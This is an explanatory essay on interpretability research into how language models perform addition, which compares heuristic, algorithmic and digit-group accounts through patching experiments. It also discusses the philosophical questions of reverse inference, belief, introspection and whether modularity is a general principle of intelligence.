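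The working that a model writes before it answers, by contrast, can affect the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 100 addition problems. One version of a model answered 89% correctly when the researchers supplied all of its own working, but 19% when they supplied two-thirds of it.

### Different labels for the same neurons

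In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that both models add with an algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number partly as positions on several dials. Adding 59 to 36 moves the hand from 6 to 5 on a dial with ten positions, and from 36 to 95 on a dial with 100. Some MLP blocks combine the two numbers into the position of their sum, and later blocks read the answer from it. At some layers, this description fitted the activations at the last token better than a general statistical summary with three times as many dimensions.

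The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the ten-position dial points to 5 would look like a heuristic for "the sum ends in 5". Whether it belongs to an algorithm depends on how the model produces and combines the dial positions, which a plot of one neuron's activity cannot show.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) offer another description, in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. They patched the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. As they had predicted, this made the answer 573 more likely, which has the units digit of 773 and the tens and hundreds digits of 578. In Llama 3 8B, such patches changed the answer to the predicted one in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. However, the groups were large, with about 60% of the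 MLP neurons in a layer belonging to one of them on average.

Baeumel and colleagues suspect that many heuristics are fragments of this digit-by-digit process. A neuron for "results from 900 to 999" responds whenever the hundreds digit is 9, and a neuron for even results depends only on the units digit. They base this on a small selection of neurons and call it preliminary.

### Which intervention could separate them

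The explanations make different predictions when a patch introduces a carry. Suppose a researcher patches the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The units of the first sum are 7 + 5 = 12, so the new units digit is 2, with 1 to carry:

| Explanation | Predicted answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Lookup table of whole sums | No reason for the units digit alone to change |
| School algorithm, with the carry stored in the units neurons | 582 |
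| Separate digit groups, with the carry stored elsewhere | 572 |
| Heuristics for a rough range and a last digit | 572 or 582, whichever fits the range better |

When Baeumel and colleagues ran this experiment, the probability of answers like 572 rose most, while the probability of answers like 582 rose much less. This is evidence against a lookup table of whole sums and against units-digit neurons that also store the carry, but it doesn't distinguish between the explanations in the last two rows of the table.

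A more decisive experiment would find the carry signal and change only that. If the model follows an algorithm, switching the signal on should raise the tens digit by exactly 1 for any pair of numbers, including pairs not used to find the signal. If the model relies on heuristics, switching it on should work for some ranges of numbers and fail for others. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes two similar attempts. One used a learned set of directions for the carry, and the other moved short stretches of the residual stream between prompts. Neither supported a simple causal account of carrying, but as the researchers point out, this doesn't show that the model has no carry information.

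Other results from 2026 extend the heuristic account but don't settle the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems in three Llama models. Many of the same neurons mattered in all three formats. Llama 3 8B solved some additions and subtractions in code or words but failed on them in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these errors, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

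Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit. But they copied late-layer activations from a run in which the model had already worked out the answer, so the patch may simply have supplied that answer. The experiment shows that the model stores results in a similar form across formats, not that it calculates them in the same way.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a related task. A model that compared only the numbers would judge 900 grams to be more than 2 kilograms. The study tested how well such heuristics and the exact rule predict a model's answers and its responses to interventions. It favours heuristics but acknowledges that its methods do not identify a unique algorithm and that one model may use both heuristics and exact calculation.

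### Objections to cognitive labels

In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned against reverse inference, or concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is using a particular mental process. The inference is weak when many processes activate the same region. Suppose a group of "arithmetic neurons" is active on 80% of arithmetic prompts and 20% of all others, and 5 prompts in every 100 involve arithmetic. The neurons will be active on 4 of those 5 prompts and on 19 of the other 95. When they are active, the chance that the prompt involves arithmetic is only 4 in 23, or 17%.

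Researchers can measure these rates on as much text as they like in language models, which is much harder to do in brains. They can also examine the unexpected cases. For example, the addition feature in Claude was active on tables of astronomical measurements, which seemed at first to have nothing to do with arithmetic. In one table, the feature was helping the model add a start time of minute 6 to a duration of about 39 minutes to predict when an observation would end. But a neuron's other uses may be unrelated, as with the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel.

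Lesions can also produce misleading labels, even in a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early home computer, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because transistors carry out simple logical operations that aren't specific to any game.

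One reply is that a lesion shows only that something breaks, whereas a swap can test a prediction about what the model will output instead. Correctly predicting that the answer will change from 1995 to 1998 is a harder test of a label than predicting an error. Another reply is to test related tasks. There is no obvious reason why a transistor that Donkey Kong needs would matter more for other climbing games than for shooting games, but Han and colleagues found that neurons selected for one task mattered more for other tasks in the same domain than for tasks in other domains. This makes it less likely that the neurons' importance is accidental, although the tasks may share something simpler than reasoning, such as producing a number.

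Another objection is that the labels come from the researcher's choice of task, not from the model. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristics by looking for patterns that people recognise. Naganna and colleagues found that only 31% of the shared neurons, averaged over the four operations, received the same heuristic labels in all three formats. The labels overlapped far more than chance would predict, but a neuron's exact labels often depended on how the researchers wrote the arithmetic problem.

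Researchers can answer this objection by finding cases where two labels imply different behaviour. "Results from 900 to 999" and "hundreds digit is 9" describe the same three-digit numbers, but only the second applies to 1,950. Whether a neuron responds to sums that equal 1,950 would therefore be evidence for one label over the other. Llama 3 splits 1,950 into more than one token, so the test would need a model that doesn't.

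In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found almost no relationship between how strongly patching linked a fact to a layer and how well editing that layer changed the fact. They located facts by restoring clean activations after corrupting the prompt with noise, then edited the weights of different layers. Which layer they edited predicted the edit's success much better than the patching effect did. This casts doubt on the claim that patching shows where a model stores a fact, since that should also be the best place to change it.

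The patching results could still be correct, because an edit can succeed by adding a new signal that overrides the stored fact later in the model, or by using a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. Some later evidence also favours localisation. Zhao and colleagues updated facts far more successfully by training a circuit than by training random connections, but random connections are a weak comparison. To show that localisation helps, researchers would need to get better results from editing a localised component than from editing a layer chosen just by trying edits in each one.

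### Real structure or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what would make any of these labels correct. Realists hold that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability research should discover it. In arithmetic, they would say the model either carries digits or does not, whatever researchers call it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead treats explanations as simplified models of the network and argues that researchers should judge them by how well they help predict and control it. On this view, the best description depends on its purpose. A list of heuristics may be best for choosing which neurons to remove, and an account in terms of digits may be best for changing one digit of an answer.

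Under pragmatism, some explanations are still better than others. Once researchers have specified which interventions' effects an explanation must predict and how they will measure its errors, its accuracy is a matter of fact. Realists need much of the same evidence to rule out rival algorithms.

Usefulness can be too narrow a standard if researchers measure it only on familiar cases. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing a model's activations to make it refuse harmful requests. If this works on the tested prompts, the researchers have shown that the intervention causes refusal under those conditions, but not that it will stop new methods of bypassing the model's safeguards, which is what a developer would want to know.

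*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions the realist assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. The dials and the heuristics could likewise describe one calculation at different levels. But if one account predicts that an intervention will produce 572 and another predicts 582, a difference in level can't reconcile them, and at least one prediction is wrong.

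The paper also argues that researchers need philosophers to clarify terms such as "belief". In early studies, researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described the result as the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that some of these probes failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a way that fits its content. Later researchers responded with new datasets and with interventions on the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria that a state can meet to different degrees, so a state can be more or less belief-like.

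A model can describe itself accurately without introspection, meaning access to its own internal states, because it has learned from text about similar models. Philosophers suggested ways to distinguish introspection from this kind of learned description, and a later study tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. The distinction also applies to Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which repeats what people usually say about addition. Even if the explanation had been correct, that alone would not have shown that Claude had observed its own calculation.

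### From similar modules to a principle of intelligence

Han and colleagues make the most ambitious cognitive claim in this field, that modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems are organised. Their reason is that brains and language models developed similar divisions through very different processes. They compare this to convergent evolution. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly.

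Their argument also bears on why brains are specialised. Active neurons use a lot of energy, which a brain might save by using only a small set for each task. Nothing in a language model's training penalises it for having many active neurons, yet the models still developed specialised ones. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest that its main benefit is to prevent interference. If the same neurons served arithmetic and social reasoning, processing one could disrupt the other, and learning more about one could damage existing knowledge of the other.

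The comparison with wings has a weakness, because bats and birds evolved wings independently, while language models learn from text that people wrote. Human writing already separates many subjects, with equations mostly in textbooks and jealousy mostly in novels. A model might develop different neurons for mathematics and social reasoning because the two usually occur in different kinds of text, even if intelligence doesn't require the division. The six models are also less independent than they seem, since all are transformers trained to predict text, much of it probably from the same sources.

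The categories also came from people, because Han and colleagues chose their 46 tasks to represent four domains known from brain research. Sorting these tasks into groups with an algorithm can show that the four domains fit them well, but not how a broader range of abilities would divide within a model. That range includes abilities that combine domains, such as working out a fair way to split a bill.

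Some evidence from other networks supports a more limited principle, that networks often divide their work. Han and colleagues cite image networks that developed separate parts for faces and objects, and small networks that were trained on several tasks and developed some neurons active for only one of them. These networks did not learn from human writing, so text cannot be the only cause of specialisation. But this evidence doesn't show that an intelligent system will divide its work into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

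Researchers could test the alternatives by changing the training data. If the separation of subjects in human text causes the division, it should weaken in a model trained on text that constantly mixes mathematics, physical events and social situations. If interference causes it, the division should persist or even strengthen with such text, because the model would need to handle several kinds of reasoning at once. Showing that intelligence *requires* modules would take a different experiment. Han and colleagues note that some people who lose one hemisphere of the brain early in life still develop nearly normal abilities, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on having two. A comparable experiment on language models would penalise specialisation during training and test whether the model could still learn all the tasks.
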